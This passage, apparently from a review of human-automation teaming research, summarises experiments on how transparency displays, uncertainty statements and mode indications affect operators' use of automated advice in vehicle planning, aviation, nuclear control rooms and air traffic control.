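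Nothing on the display marks either error. The most detailed version puts a green outline around the bar of the vehicle the aid calculated to be better, even if the calculation is wrong. To catch a mistake, the operator has to find the symbols on a path, compare each with the graph, and work out whether any difference changes the total. A decision path makes it easier to examine a particular case but, unlike an amber light or a low confidence figure, does not prompt the operator to do so.

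### Adding reasoning, then uncertainty

An aid can also calculate correctly and still be wrong because it lacks some information. Mercado and colleagues (2016) studied such errors in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Their participants directed several uninhabited vehicles, and for each mission a software agent offered a first and a second choice of plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report.

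The first display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a diagram whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third added statements of uncertainty, such as that the effect of fog on speed was unknown, and made the affected wedges and vehicle icons transparent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports the rates in the first two columns below, or the gains from which they can be calculated. The values in the other columns are approximate because they come from applying the formulas given earlier to these averages.

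| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.83 | −0.29 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.57 | −0.34 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.11 | −0.17 |

Showing the agent's reasoning raised correct use by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. The statements of uncertainty added 14 points to correct rejection but only 2 to correct use, which was not a significant difference. Bhaskara suggests that the statements encouraged people to question the agent. Participants did not reject more of the correct advice, as they would have if the statements had only made them more suspicious in general. Neither response time nor workload increased.

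These are the best results for a decision path in this line of research, but the task was favourable in two ways. The agent was wrong on more than a third of missions, so participants had good reason to check. The supporting information on the display was also always accurate, as Bhaskara notes, so participants had to compare a true account of what the agent had considered with messages it had not used. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of an agent that lists three constraints behind its plan. An operator who knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant can tell the agent to ignore it. The account itself contains no mistake, whereas the vehicle mission contained a wrong sum.

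The vehicle mission shows how uncertainty about the environment can differ from confidence in the advice. Suppose the thunderstorm will add between 8 and 20 minutes to the aircraft's trip, with every value equally likely. Each vehicle has 40% of the weight from the other scores, so time decides between them, and the ground vehicle is faster only if the delay is more than 12 minutes. The chance that Plan A is right is therefore 8 in 12, or 67%. Suppose instead that the storm's effect is certain, but the extra fuel for the ground vehicle could be anything from 2 to 10. Its total would be between 22 and 30, still well below the aircraft's 38, so Plan A would be right in every case.

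In both cases the display could truthfully report that an effect is uncertain, but only the first is a reason to doubt the advice. The operator needs to see the decision path to tell the two cases apart. Mercado and colleagues always showed uncertainty together with reasoning, so their experiment does not show what effect the uncertainty statements would have had alone.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar sequence of three displays for defending a base with a team of vehicles. With the more detailed displays, people performed better and calibrated their trust better, but took longer to respond. Their perceived workload did not rise significantly. Bhaskara describes a 2016 report on the same project, in which the agent displayed both an uncertainty and the assumption it had made to deal with it, such as that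 the length of a search was uncertain and it had assumed a quick one. Stating the assumption gives the operator something specific to check. However, the display with these statements had the lowest usability ratings, and the team did not report full statistics.

Extra detail can also cancel the benefit of an explanation. Bhaskara reviews an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent advised people guiding a convoy to change route. People accepted wrong advice less often when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. The improvement disappeared when the agent also gave the age of the information, such as one hour. An operator who reads that a fog report is an hour old still does not know whether the fog has lifted. Across the five studies in the review, showing the agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding projections and uncertainty did not reliably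 improve it further.

### Checking, stakes and the aid's reliability

In the Western Australian experiments, the errors are in the aid's own calculation, so checking takes more work. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured how often participants checked. They could verify the advice with a calculator but lost money each time they did. The researchers also varied how expensive mistakes were from mission to mission.

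People with the more detailed display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. The detail also removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-stakes missions, but it did not change their workload. The display may have replaced the calculator, so that people reached the same accuracy with less effort, or it may have reassured them. The experiment shows no harm to accuracy from reduced checking, but it does not show that people used the time saved to find errors. Higher stakes did improve error detection, as people verified more and rejected more of the wrong advice, and they also reported a higher workload.

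Gegoff and colleagues then varied the aid's reliability. They assigned 193 people to one of four groups, each using an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable and a display that showed either only the final scores or the full calculation. Each participant completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds for each. The researchers counted the aid as reliable on a mission only if both its information and its recommendation were right. Its recommendations were therefore right somewhat more often than 65% or 90% of the time, because some were right despite errors in the information.

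People made correct decisions faster when the aid showed its full calculation than when it showed only final scores (13.5 against 18.0 seconds on average), and they rated their workload lower (53 against 58 out of 100). Their hit rate was also higher (94% against 88%), with most of the difference coming from the less reliable aid. With final scores only, the hit rate was clearly lower for the 65% reliable aid than for the 90% reliable aid, but with the full calculation there was no statistically reliable difference between them. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that showing the calculation prevented the disuse that an unreliable aid usually causes.

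That conclusion depends on an unusual way of scoring. On every mission, participants also judged whether the aid's information was accurate, and they scored a hit only if they were right about both the plan and the information. Someone who accepted a correct plan but overlooked a harmless error did not score a hit, despite making full use of the advice. Part of the gain may therefore come from participants recognizing errors better rather than from reduced disuse. Asking about accuracy 120 times also pushes people to check, so operators who aren't asked might use the same display less carefully.

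Showing the full calculation did not raise the correct rejection rate overall. Among people who saw it, those with the 65% aid rejected 76% of wrong advice, while those with the 90% aid rejected only 65%. Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the calculation less closely when the aid was usually right. The evidence for this is limited. People with the 90% aid who saw only the final scores rejected 67% of wrong advice, so adding the full calculation did not noticeably lower the rate. The 90% aid also made errors on only 12 missions, and some of those errors were harmless, so each participant had few chances to reject wrong advice.

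Having too little time also makes checking harder. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. They used the aid more accurately with the more detailed display, but the added detail did not make up for the accuracy they lost when they had only 12 seconds.

### Information without a recommendation

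If people stop checking because they already have an answer, one remedy would be to show them the aid's calculations without its recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 142 students in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025). One group saw only the map and the weights, another also saw the aid's final scores, and a third saw the full calculation. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one.

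Students chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions when they had both a recommendation and added information. They chose correctly on about 86% with the recommendation alone, going by the averages for the whole experiment, and on 86% with the information alone, which was not significantly better than having neither. People who combined the advice with its reasons therefore did better than the aid would have done by itself and better than they did without its advice, which many combinations of people and aids fail to achieve.

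The students examined the information slightly more closely when they had to decide alone. They correctly judged whether it was accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to make up for the loss of the advice. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted that information would help more without a recommendation, but in comparisons they had planned in advance, it helped only alongside one. This reversal is uncertain because a separate statistical test showed no interaction between advice and information.

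Operators took 19.9 seconds to reach a correct decision when the aid showed only its final scores, compared with 15.7 seconds when it showed the full calculation and 14.2 seconds when it gave no added information. Workload was also higher with the final scores than with the full calculation (59 against 53). Operators who see only the final scores have to reconstruct the calculation, whereas those who see all of it only have to compare symbols and numbers. The comparison with no added information is less fair because only the other two groups had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate.

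### Prompts to check, and detail on request

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct remedy in an experiment. Some participants received feedback when their trust in the aid was inappropriate. It told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but not which of the aid's sums was wrong. The feedback did not make their use of the aid more accurate or strengthen the effect of a detailed display. The detailed display improved accuracy, decision time and workload with or without the feedback.

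Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let operators choose when to see the detail. They reasoned that people who ask for information are more likely to read it thoroughly. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, the same aid was right on 80% of missions. Each student completed 50 missions with the less detailed display, 50 with the more detailed one and 50 with a choice between them.

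Students chose the more detailed display on 39% of missions in Experiment 1 and 43% in Experiment 2, or 41% overall, even though doing so caused no delay. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it and 16 always did. In Experiment 1, students rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. The missions on which they chose more detail averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. Higher stakes did not make students choose the detailed display more often.

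Letting students choose when to see more detail did not improve their decisions compared with either fixed display. A weakness of this strategy is that people have to know when they need help. A mission with one obvious factor looks easy, but the aid can still get that factor wrong, and an operator who leaves the graph closed is less likely to notice. Tatasciore and colleagues could not test whether students asked for detail too rarely, because the missions on which they asked were probably harder.

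The fixed displays gave a weaker result than in the group's earlier work. Hit rates were higher with the more detailed display in both experiments, but d′ did not increase significantly overall in either. In Experiment 1, missions with more and less detail alternated at random, and students previewed each mission before seeing the advice, which may have reduced the benefit. Experiment 2 used separate blocks and no preview. d′ did not differ between the displays in the first block, but by the third it was about 0.6 standard deviations higher with the detailed display. People may need practice before they can use the graph efficiently.

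### What the pooled analyses find

Because these results differed from earlier ones, Tatasciore and colleagues combined six of the group's experiments, including the two new ones. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments and gives more precise results more weight. On average, the detailed display raised hit rates and d′, shortened decisions, lowered workload and increased trust. It also made participants more inclined to agree with the aid and did not improve correct rejection.

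Two wider meta-analyses reach different conclusions. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency to Enhance Models*, found a large fall in errors. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude from ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. The table compares the three analyses, using the figures for Sargent and colleagues that Short quotes.

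| Analysis | Evidence combined | Outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Six experiments by one group with the vehicle task | Hits, correct rejections, d′, bias, time, workload, trust | Better hits and d′, no better correct rejection |
| Sargent and colleagues | Several kinds of transparency, including explanations, raw data and the aid's own confidence | Errors, dependence on the aid, trust | Errors −0.99, dependence +0.45, trust +0.81 |
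| Rajabiyazdi | Ten studies of transparency | Task performance | No firm conclusion that performance improves on average |

If the figures from Sargent and colleagues are standardised differences, the usual unit in such analyses, transparency reduced errors by about one standard deviation. That is a very large effect, about twice the 0.5 standard deviations by which added information improved accuracy in 2025 for students who had a recommendation. But by Short's account, their definition of transparency includes raw data and confidence ratings as well as decision paths, so the figure is not a good estimate of the benefit of adding a graph of the aid's calculations.

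Rajabiyazdi's result is not evidence that transparency has no effect. The analysis estimates the average effect across all studies comparable to the ten, and an average from ten studies can be too imprecise to rule out either no benefit or a substantial one. "Task performance" may also combine outcomes that transparency affects differently. A display might raise acceptance of correct advice but leave correct rejection unchanged, so the pooled figure depends on which measure is used. The six vehicle experiments are easier to interpret because the task, the aid's errors and the scoring hardly changed, but for the same reason they are less informative about other kinds of work.

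Results from individual experiments are also mixed. Drawing on a wider review, Short lists five studies in which greater transparency did not improve accuracy and reports that none found a significant loss. But accuracy then fell significantly in Short's own first snowfall experiment, described earlier.

### Does detail only persuade people to agree?

The main objection to decision paths is that they work by persuading the operator. An operator who sees neat bars, numbers and a green outline may accept the advice because it looks well supported, without checking anything against the map. The results seem to fit this explanation, since hits and agreement increased but correct rejection did not improve.

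If more detail only made people readier to agree with the aid, their sensitivity (d′) would stay the same, so comparing d′ at the two levels of detail tests this explanation. The table illustrates the test with the hit rates from Experiment 1 by Tatasciore and colleagues (88% with less detail and 92% with more) and an assumed starting rate of 70% for correct rejections.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
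|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less detail | 88% | 70% | 1.70 | −0.33 | 84% |
| More detail, persuasion only | 92% | 62% | 1.70 | −0.56 | 86% |
| More detail, no change in correct rejection | 92% | 70% | 1.93 | −0.44 | 88% |

Experiment 1 resembles the row for persuasion, because sensitivity did not differ between the displays and c moved from −0.30 to −0.48. Correct rejection was lowest with the detailed display, but not significantly so. The six experiments together resemble the last row, because d′ rose and correct rejection did not change reliably. On the pooled evidence, detail helps operators tell correct advice from wrong advice, so the simplest form of the objection is mistaken.

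But part of the objection still holds. An operator whose d′ rose from 1.70 to 1.93 with no change in c would accept about 90% of correct advice and reject about 74% of wrong advice. The operator in the last row has the same d′ but rejects only 70% of wrong advice, because of a stronger leaning towards agreement. Operators in these experiments became better at judging the advice but also more willing to accept it, and for wrong advice the two changes roughly cancelled out.

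Even persuasion alone raises the share of correct decisions in the table. In 100 missions, operators would reject about three fewer good plans and accept nearly two more bad ones. This does more harm than good once accepting a bad plan is about twice as bad as rejecting a good one, which is likely in much military and medical work.

Short quotes figures from Sargent and colleagues that suggest a similar limit. Transparency reduced errors by 1.02 in routine operation but by only 0.44 when the automation failed, which is when the operator most needs to notice a problem. People's dependence on the automation also rose by 0.92 during failures. This seems to contradict the fall in errors, but the two figures may come from different studies.

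The experiments do not show why correct rejection is so hard to improve. People may not look at the calculation once they have a recommendation, or they may look and miss the mistake. Gegoff and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations by tracking eye movements, or by covering parts of the display until the operator uncovers them. Mercado and colleagues found large gains in correct rejection, so improvement is possible, but their experiment differed in three ways that could each explain the gains: their agent was wrong more often, its account of its reasoning was always accurate, and its most successful display also showed people what the agent did not know.

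## Automation modes: explaining what a system is doing and where it may fail

A decision path explains a recommendation that the operator can still reject. Autopilots and plant controllers usually act without making a recommendation first, so the operator has to decide whether to let them continue. To decide, the operator needs to know which automation mode, or set of goals and rules, is active.

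### A mode error near Strasbourg

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountainside on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. The crew could set the autopilot's descent as an angle or a vertical speed. An entry of 33 meant a 3.3° descent in Flight Path Angle mode but 3,300 feet per minute in Vertical Speed mode, because the panel showed only the first two digits of the rate. French accident investigators concluded that the crew had probably wanted 3.3° but had left the autopilot in Vertical Speed mode.

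At a ground speed of 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet per minute, so a 3.3° descent loses 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or roughly 820 feet, each minute. In the wrong mode, the aircraft descends four times as fast.

This is a mode error, in which the same input has different effects in different modes and the operator misjudges which mode is active. According to the investigators, the pilots entered the number they intended and the autopilot carried it out correctly. Airbus later changed the panel to show vertical speed with four digits, so that 3,300 no longer looked like 3.3. The change made the two modes look different without adding any explanation of how the autopilot worked.

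### What a mode display has to show

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) write that an interface can convey a system's state, modes and limitations, and make its present and future actions predictable. The table applies these points to the two descent modes.

| What to show | Flight Path Angle mode | Vertical Speed mode |
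|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Its name and unit: degrees | Its name and unit: feet per minute |
| Goal | Hold a descent angle of 3.3° | Hold a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute |
| What it controls | The aircraft's climb or descent | The same |
| What will trigger a change | The pilot selects another mode, or the aircraft nears the altitude at which it should level off | The same |
| Where it may fail | It takes no account of the ground below | The same |

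Uncertainty about a system's behaviour differs from uncertainty about its advice. When the vehicle aid recommends Plan A, nobody can be sure that Plan A is better, because the rain may spread. An autopilot's active mode is recorded in its software, so only the operator is uncertain about it, and a good display can remove that uncertainty completely. A confidence figure would not have helped at Strasbourg, because an autopilot that almost never fails to hold the selected descent rate would correctly be labelled 99%, even in the wrong mode.

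The last row of the table is harder to fill in, because a system may not detect its own limits. Skraaning (2024), in the lecture *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separates faults in the automation, such as programming errors, from failures in which the automation works as designed. For example, it may act on readings from a faulty sensor or work against another automatic system.

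*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the US Department of Energy, describes a failure of this sort in the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down during manual flight if a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Faulty sensors activated it before two fatal crashes. The cockpit did not display its activity, and the flight crew manual did not mention it. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about the system only after the first crash. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS had no reason to check whether it was active, unlike the Strasbourg crew, who knew about both of the modes they could confuse.

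Skraaning and colleagues accept that some functions may not need a display. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without alerting the driver, and they see little reason to add a display of how it works. Boeing's designers had also treated MCAS as a function that would never need human intervention. Designers who hide a function are therefore predicting that it will not fail in a way the operator has to deal with. Showing every function also has a drawback, because each indication draws attention away from the others.

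### Showing what will trigger a change

Some automation changes mode without the operator's instruction. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested a display that gave the reasons for such changes. Twenty-four US Army aviators used a computer to respond to warning lights, set radios, keep a cursor on a target and balance fuel tanks, all at the same time. The system estimated their workload from the current mix of tasks. It took over a task when the estimate rose above an upper threshold and handed one back when the estimate fell below a lower threshold.

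Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In all four, switches on the screen showed which jobs were automated. In two of them, a panel also showed the workload estimate and both thresholds. The researchers varied whether the system changed the jobs over by itself or only suggested the change. They paused the task to ask the aviators about the current situation, its meaning (for example, which jobs the system had recently automated) and what would happen next. The table gives average scores, where 1 is a perfect answer.

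| Panel | Who decides on the change | Understanding | Anticipation | Rated workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | System | 0.70 | 0.21 | 61 |
| No | Aviator | 0.85 | 0.36 | 62 |
| Yes | System | 0.57 | 0.72 | 62 |
| Yes | Aviator | 0.82 | 0.54 | 60 |

Vogl and colleagues' recommendation to hide the panel by default has weak support. They conclude that the panel raised workload and impaired awareness. On average, understanding was lower with the panel, but anticipation was much higher and rated workload hardly changed. Their overall workload measure combines ratings, physical signs and task scores, and several of the task scores were better with the panel.

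The effect of consent is clearer. Aviators understood the situation better when they approved each change, with or without the panel. Requiring approval before a mode change gives the operator a reason to notice it, but also one more decision to make.

### Three experiments in a nuclear plant simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on displays of automatic activity. The participants in all three were licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. These results deserve particular attention because 12 of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used people without expertise in the job.

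Experiments 1 and 2 concerned automation that works on individual parts of the plant. An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold, and a controller keeps a quantity such as a water level at a set value. Other automatic functions keep equipment within limits, protect it or run a fixed program. The crews operated the plant themselves and responded when something went wrong. With the conventional interface, they had to infer much of the automatic activity from its effects. The more transparent interface showed this activity next to the relevant component, added separate displays for examining controllers and programs in detail, and gave verbal messages.

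In Experiment 1, the messages reported which equipment had failed but not why, and crews rated their situation awareness no higher than with the conventional interface. Experiment 2 also tested messages that gave the cause. Such a message would read "the pump has stopped because its inlet pressure is low" instead of "the pump has stopped". Situation awareness ratings were higher with these messages than with messages that left out the cause or with no messages.

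In Experiment 3, the automation carried out the procedures for starting the plant from cold. The crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. Two extra displays showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, and past and upcoming actions. Without these displays, the crew had to work out the state of the plant from readings such as temperatures and pressures.

The table compares the transparent interface with the conventional one, based on van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of the results. The summary gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

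| Measure | Automation of components (Experiments 1 and 2) | Automation of procedures (Experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No difference in Experiment 1, better in Experiment 2 when messages gave causes | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to faults and disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of abnormal plant readings | Better | Worse |
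| Completion of the task's goals | Better | No difference |

In Experiment 3, crews with the extra displays also checked system information less often. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency brings the expected benefits for automation of components, but that designers should be cautious about extending it to automation that takes over whole procedures.

The evidence from Experiment 1 may be weaker than this conclusion suggests. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, describe two experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that are probably the same two. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction, using an interface that reported automatic activity explicitly or one that left them to infer it. In the first experiment, the choice of interface had no clear effect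 on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the results identified changes that the interface needed. The second experiment found a clear effect. If these are the same experiments, much of the evidence for transparency comes from the second, and a designer who only adds a report of automatic activity should not expect the full benefit.

### Why the results differed

Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank starts to leak, its controller opens the feed valve further to keep the water at the set level, so the level reading stays normal. A display that shows the automation's activity beside the state of the equipment helps the operator notice this. The operator can see the valve opening wider while the level holds steady, which is evidence of a leak.

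A display of procedure steps does not offer the same comparison. It might correctly show that the automation has filled the tank and moved on to the next step without revealing the leak, which the operator has to find in the plant readings. In Experiment 3, crews without the extra displays could follow the start-up only through those readings. Crews with the displays could follow the automation's progress instead, which may be why they noticed fewer abnormal readings.

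Skraaning and colleagues write that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks, citing a simulator experiment from 2009 that appears to be Experiment 3. The results fit distraction better than overload, because the crews did not report a higher workload. The crews may have found the displays easy to follow and given the plant less attention as a result.

When an automated procedure marks a step as complete, the work continues and the operator has no reason to check whether the mark is right. Taylor and colleagues tested a computerised procedure system in 2017, according to a presentation from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. The system put a green tick beside a step if the plant met its requirement and a red cross if it did not. When the automatic check failed, the participants, who were not licensed operators, noticed the wrong crosses but not the wrong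 ticks. A wrong cross holds up the procedure, so someone has to investigate.

The three simulator experiments cannot show which explanation is right because several things changed together in Experiment 3: the automation had wider responsibilities, the crew mostly monitored instead of operating, and the new information was on separate displays instead of beside the components. An experiment that showed procedure automation's actions next to the valves and pumps it was working on would help separate the effect of the display's position from that of the crew's role. Skraaning described new experiments in 2024 on failures that automation hides, with individual operators using a simulator of a small modular reactor. One aim is to find interventions that help operators handle such failures.

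### Explaining why an aid might make mistakes

Mode displays describe what a system is doing now. A designer can also tell operators in advance where a system is likely to fail. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, examined the effect of such an explanation in three studies with Cameron University students. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer.

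At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who had learned why the aid might err kept more of their trust and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted, so the explanation did not make their reliance more appropriate.

An explanation that makes people more forgiving of an aid's mistakes can help or harm, depending on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a student working alone is right on 80% of slides. Letting the aid decide every time gains ten percentage points if the aid is right on 90% of slides, and loses ten if it is right on 70%. The explanation corrects disuse in the first case and causes misuse in the second.

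Such an explanation moves the response bias towards agreement. An explanation raises sensitivity only if it points to something the operator can see on a particular slide. "The aid sometimes makes mistakes in woodland" helps a little, because the operator can see which slides show woodland. "The aid mistakes upright shadows for soldiers" helps more, because the operator can look for a shadow where the aid reported a soldier. The explanation can also reassure operators that the designers understand the problem, but trust in the designers is not a reason to accept the aid's answer on a particular slide.

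### Warning about one system among several

Operators have to remember explanations given before a task. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, tested a warning given during the task. In their study, 271 naval aviation trainees supervised several uninhabited aircraft in a 42-minute simulated mission. The trainees used three automated systems without being told that the systems differed in reliability. Halfway through the mission, they received an alert that the least reliable system might falter.

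After the alert, performance improved with that system, got worse with one of the other two, and did not improve across the three together. Since the comparison is between earlier and later parts of a mission, practice may explain some of the improvement and tiredness some of the decline. But neither easily explains why performance with the two systems changed in opposite directions.

Limited attention could produce this pattern. Suppose systems A, B and C each give 60 pieces of advice in the second half of a mission. The operator has time to check 60 of the 180, and checking a piece of advice always reveals any mistake in it. The table shows what happens if a warning about A leads the operator to spend all 60 checks on A.

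| System | Reliability | Mistakes | Caught with 20 checks each | Caught with all checks on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 80% | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 95% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 39 | 13 | 24 |

The operator now catches 16 more mistakes by A and five fewer by B and C. This reduces the total harm from missed mistakes if all mistakes are equally harmful, but increases it if a mistake by B or C does more than 3.2 times as much harm as one by A. For example, A might choose camera angles while B keeps the aircraft apart. A warning about A can then make the mission more dangerous even though it is accurate and the operator acts on it.

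Two other explanations would call for different remedies. The trainees may have taken a warning about one system as a sign that the others were sound, and accepted more of those systems' mistakes. Or they may have become suspicious of automation in general and rejected good advice from a system that had not changed. Hit rates and correct rejection rates for each system could help distinguish these cases. For the system with which the trainees performed worse, the hit rate would fall if suspicion had spread, and the correct rejection rate would fall if they had moved their attention elsewhere or felt reassured.

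Devlin and colleagues recommend that a warning describe what the specific system can currently do and any unintended effects on the rest of the operator's work. In the example, the alert could name A, state that B still needs its usual checks, and disappear when A recovers. Better wording won't help an operator who has no time for the extra checks. The designer would then have to reduce the work, perhaps by switching A off or giving its task to someone else.

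## Conflict resolution: advice to air traffic controllers and ship navigators

A traffic conflict is a predicted loss of safe separation between two vehicles. In the airspace where airliners cruise, two aircraft lose separation when they are within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. An aid that detects a conflict can issue a resolution advisory, a recommended manoeuvre to keep the two apart. The controller has limited time to judge the advisory because other aircraft also need attention. A conflict usually has several workable solutions, so a controller may reject good advice because they would have solved the problem another way.

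### From prediction to advisory

Suppose aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north at the same altitude, both at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. A is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 46 miles from it. An aid could proceed as follows:

1. Project both aircraft forward along their present courses.
2. Find their closest approach. For equal speeds and a right-angle crossing, this is the difference between their distances to the crossing point divided by √2. Here it is 6/√2, or 4.2 miles, and it will occur in 5.4 minutes.
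3. Compare the result with the 5-mile minimum. Since 4.2 is less than 5, there is a conflict.
4. Look for manoeuvres that remove it. At its present speed, A would still pass too close on any heading from about 1° left to 17° right of its current one.
5. Choose a manoeuvre outside that range and present it, for example "turn A 20° right", which takes A behind B.

The prediction depends on B's speed over the ground, which changes with the wind. The table shows the closest approach in nautical miles if B flies 15 knots slower or faster than forecast. It ignores the time A takes to turn.

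| A's manoeuvre | B slower | B as forecast | B faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 2° left, passing ahead of B | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 5° left, passing ahead of B | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 20° right, passing behind B | 5.7 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

A 3% change in one aircraft's speed determines whether there is a conflict. The 2° turn is safe only if the forecast is roughly right, while the last two manoeuvres keep the aircraft more than 5 miles apart in every column. Intent is also uncertain, and the whole table is wrong if B's pilot is about to descend or turn at a waypoint.

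A display can help with these uncertainties in several ways.

| What to show | In the example | What the controller can check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted closest approach | 6.4 miles, or 5.7 if B is slower | How much error the advice can tolerate |
| Unsafe headings | A red band from 1° left to 17° right | Whether the advised heading is clear, and which others are |
| Rejected alternatives | 2° left: too little margin | Whether the aid overlooked a better manoeuvre |
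| Reason for the choice | A gives way because B is on its right; B stays level | Whether the rule and the assumption fit this case |

If B is about to descend, only the last row shows the controller a specific assumption to question. The closest approach would look reassuring because the aid calculated it from the same mistaken assumption.

### Advice in the controller's own style

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) examined whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving conflicts. In the main experiment, sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland worked on short scenarios in which all aircraft flew at one altitude and there was no wind. When a controller selected an aircraft, a ring around it showed headings in red if they would lead to a conflict within two minutes, and in yellow if they would lead to one in two to five minutes.

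In the first week, the controllers resolved the conflicts by hand. Each conflict came up four times, with the map rotated and the exit points renamed to disguise the repetition. In the fourth week, they saw the same conflicts with advice they believed came from an automated aid. Half the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's solution that was also safe but differed in which aircraft moved, the type of manoeuvre or its direction. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion, and said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

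The table gives the results for 512 pieces of advice, first by whose solution it was and then by how busy the traffic was.

| | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s |
| Busy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 s |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 s |

Matching the advice to the controller raised acceptance by 18 percentage points. But all the advice was workable, so the experiment measured only how often controllers accepted workable advice (the hit rate), not how often they rejected unworkable advice (the correct rejection rate). It therefore cannot show whether matching helped controllers judge advice more accurately or just made them more willing to agree. Rejecting advice also did not necessarily lead to a worse result, since a controller who turned down a colleague's solution may have found an equally good one.

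Busy traffic raised acceptance by almost as much as matching did, even though the advice was no better. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not evaluate the advice fully. Westin also warns that personalised advice can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. An aid that learned a controller's habits would presumably learn the bad ones too, so its mistakes would look familiar to the controller who has to catch them.

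The controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions, possibly because people do not solve the same conflict identically each time. Westin found that the solutions controllers produced by hand were consistent in broad strategy, such as which aircraft should pass in front and whether to move one aircraft or both, but inconsistent in details such as the direction and angle of a turn. A personalised aid would therefore do better to match a controller's broad strategy than to copy an exact heading.

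Another possible reason is a bias against automation. Westin tested this with five experienced controllers, telling them that some advice came from another controller and some from a machine. They accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. Acceptance also did not always mean agreement, because some of the controllers reported accepting advice they disagreed with.

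### What more transparent displays added

Westin's third experiment tested two versions of the diagram on nine trainee controllers. The simpler version was the ring of unsafe headings, which applies only to the aircraft's current speed. The more transparent version showed unsafe combinations of heading and speed as triangles, which made the relationship between the conflicting aircraft easier to see.

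The trainees understood the triangles better and strongly preferred them, but neither acceptance nor performance changed significantly. With the triangles, they used speed changes more often, alone or with a turn. This complicates the comparison, because Westin had recorded each trainee's "own" solutions with the simpler ring, and advice that matched those solutions may not have matched the trainee's style with the triangles. With only nine people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

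Both groups of advice came with some view of the unsafe headings, so the experiment does not measure what the diagram adds to a plain radar screen. In one earlier study that Westin cites, the diagram reduced novices' workload in heavy traffic and increased the separation between aircraft without reducing traffic flow. In another, experienced controllers who used the diagram chose more cautious solutions, which made routes longer.

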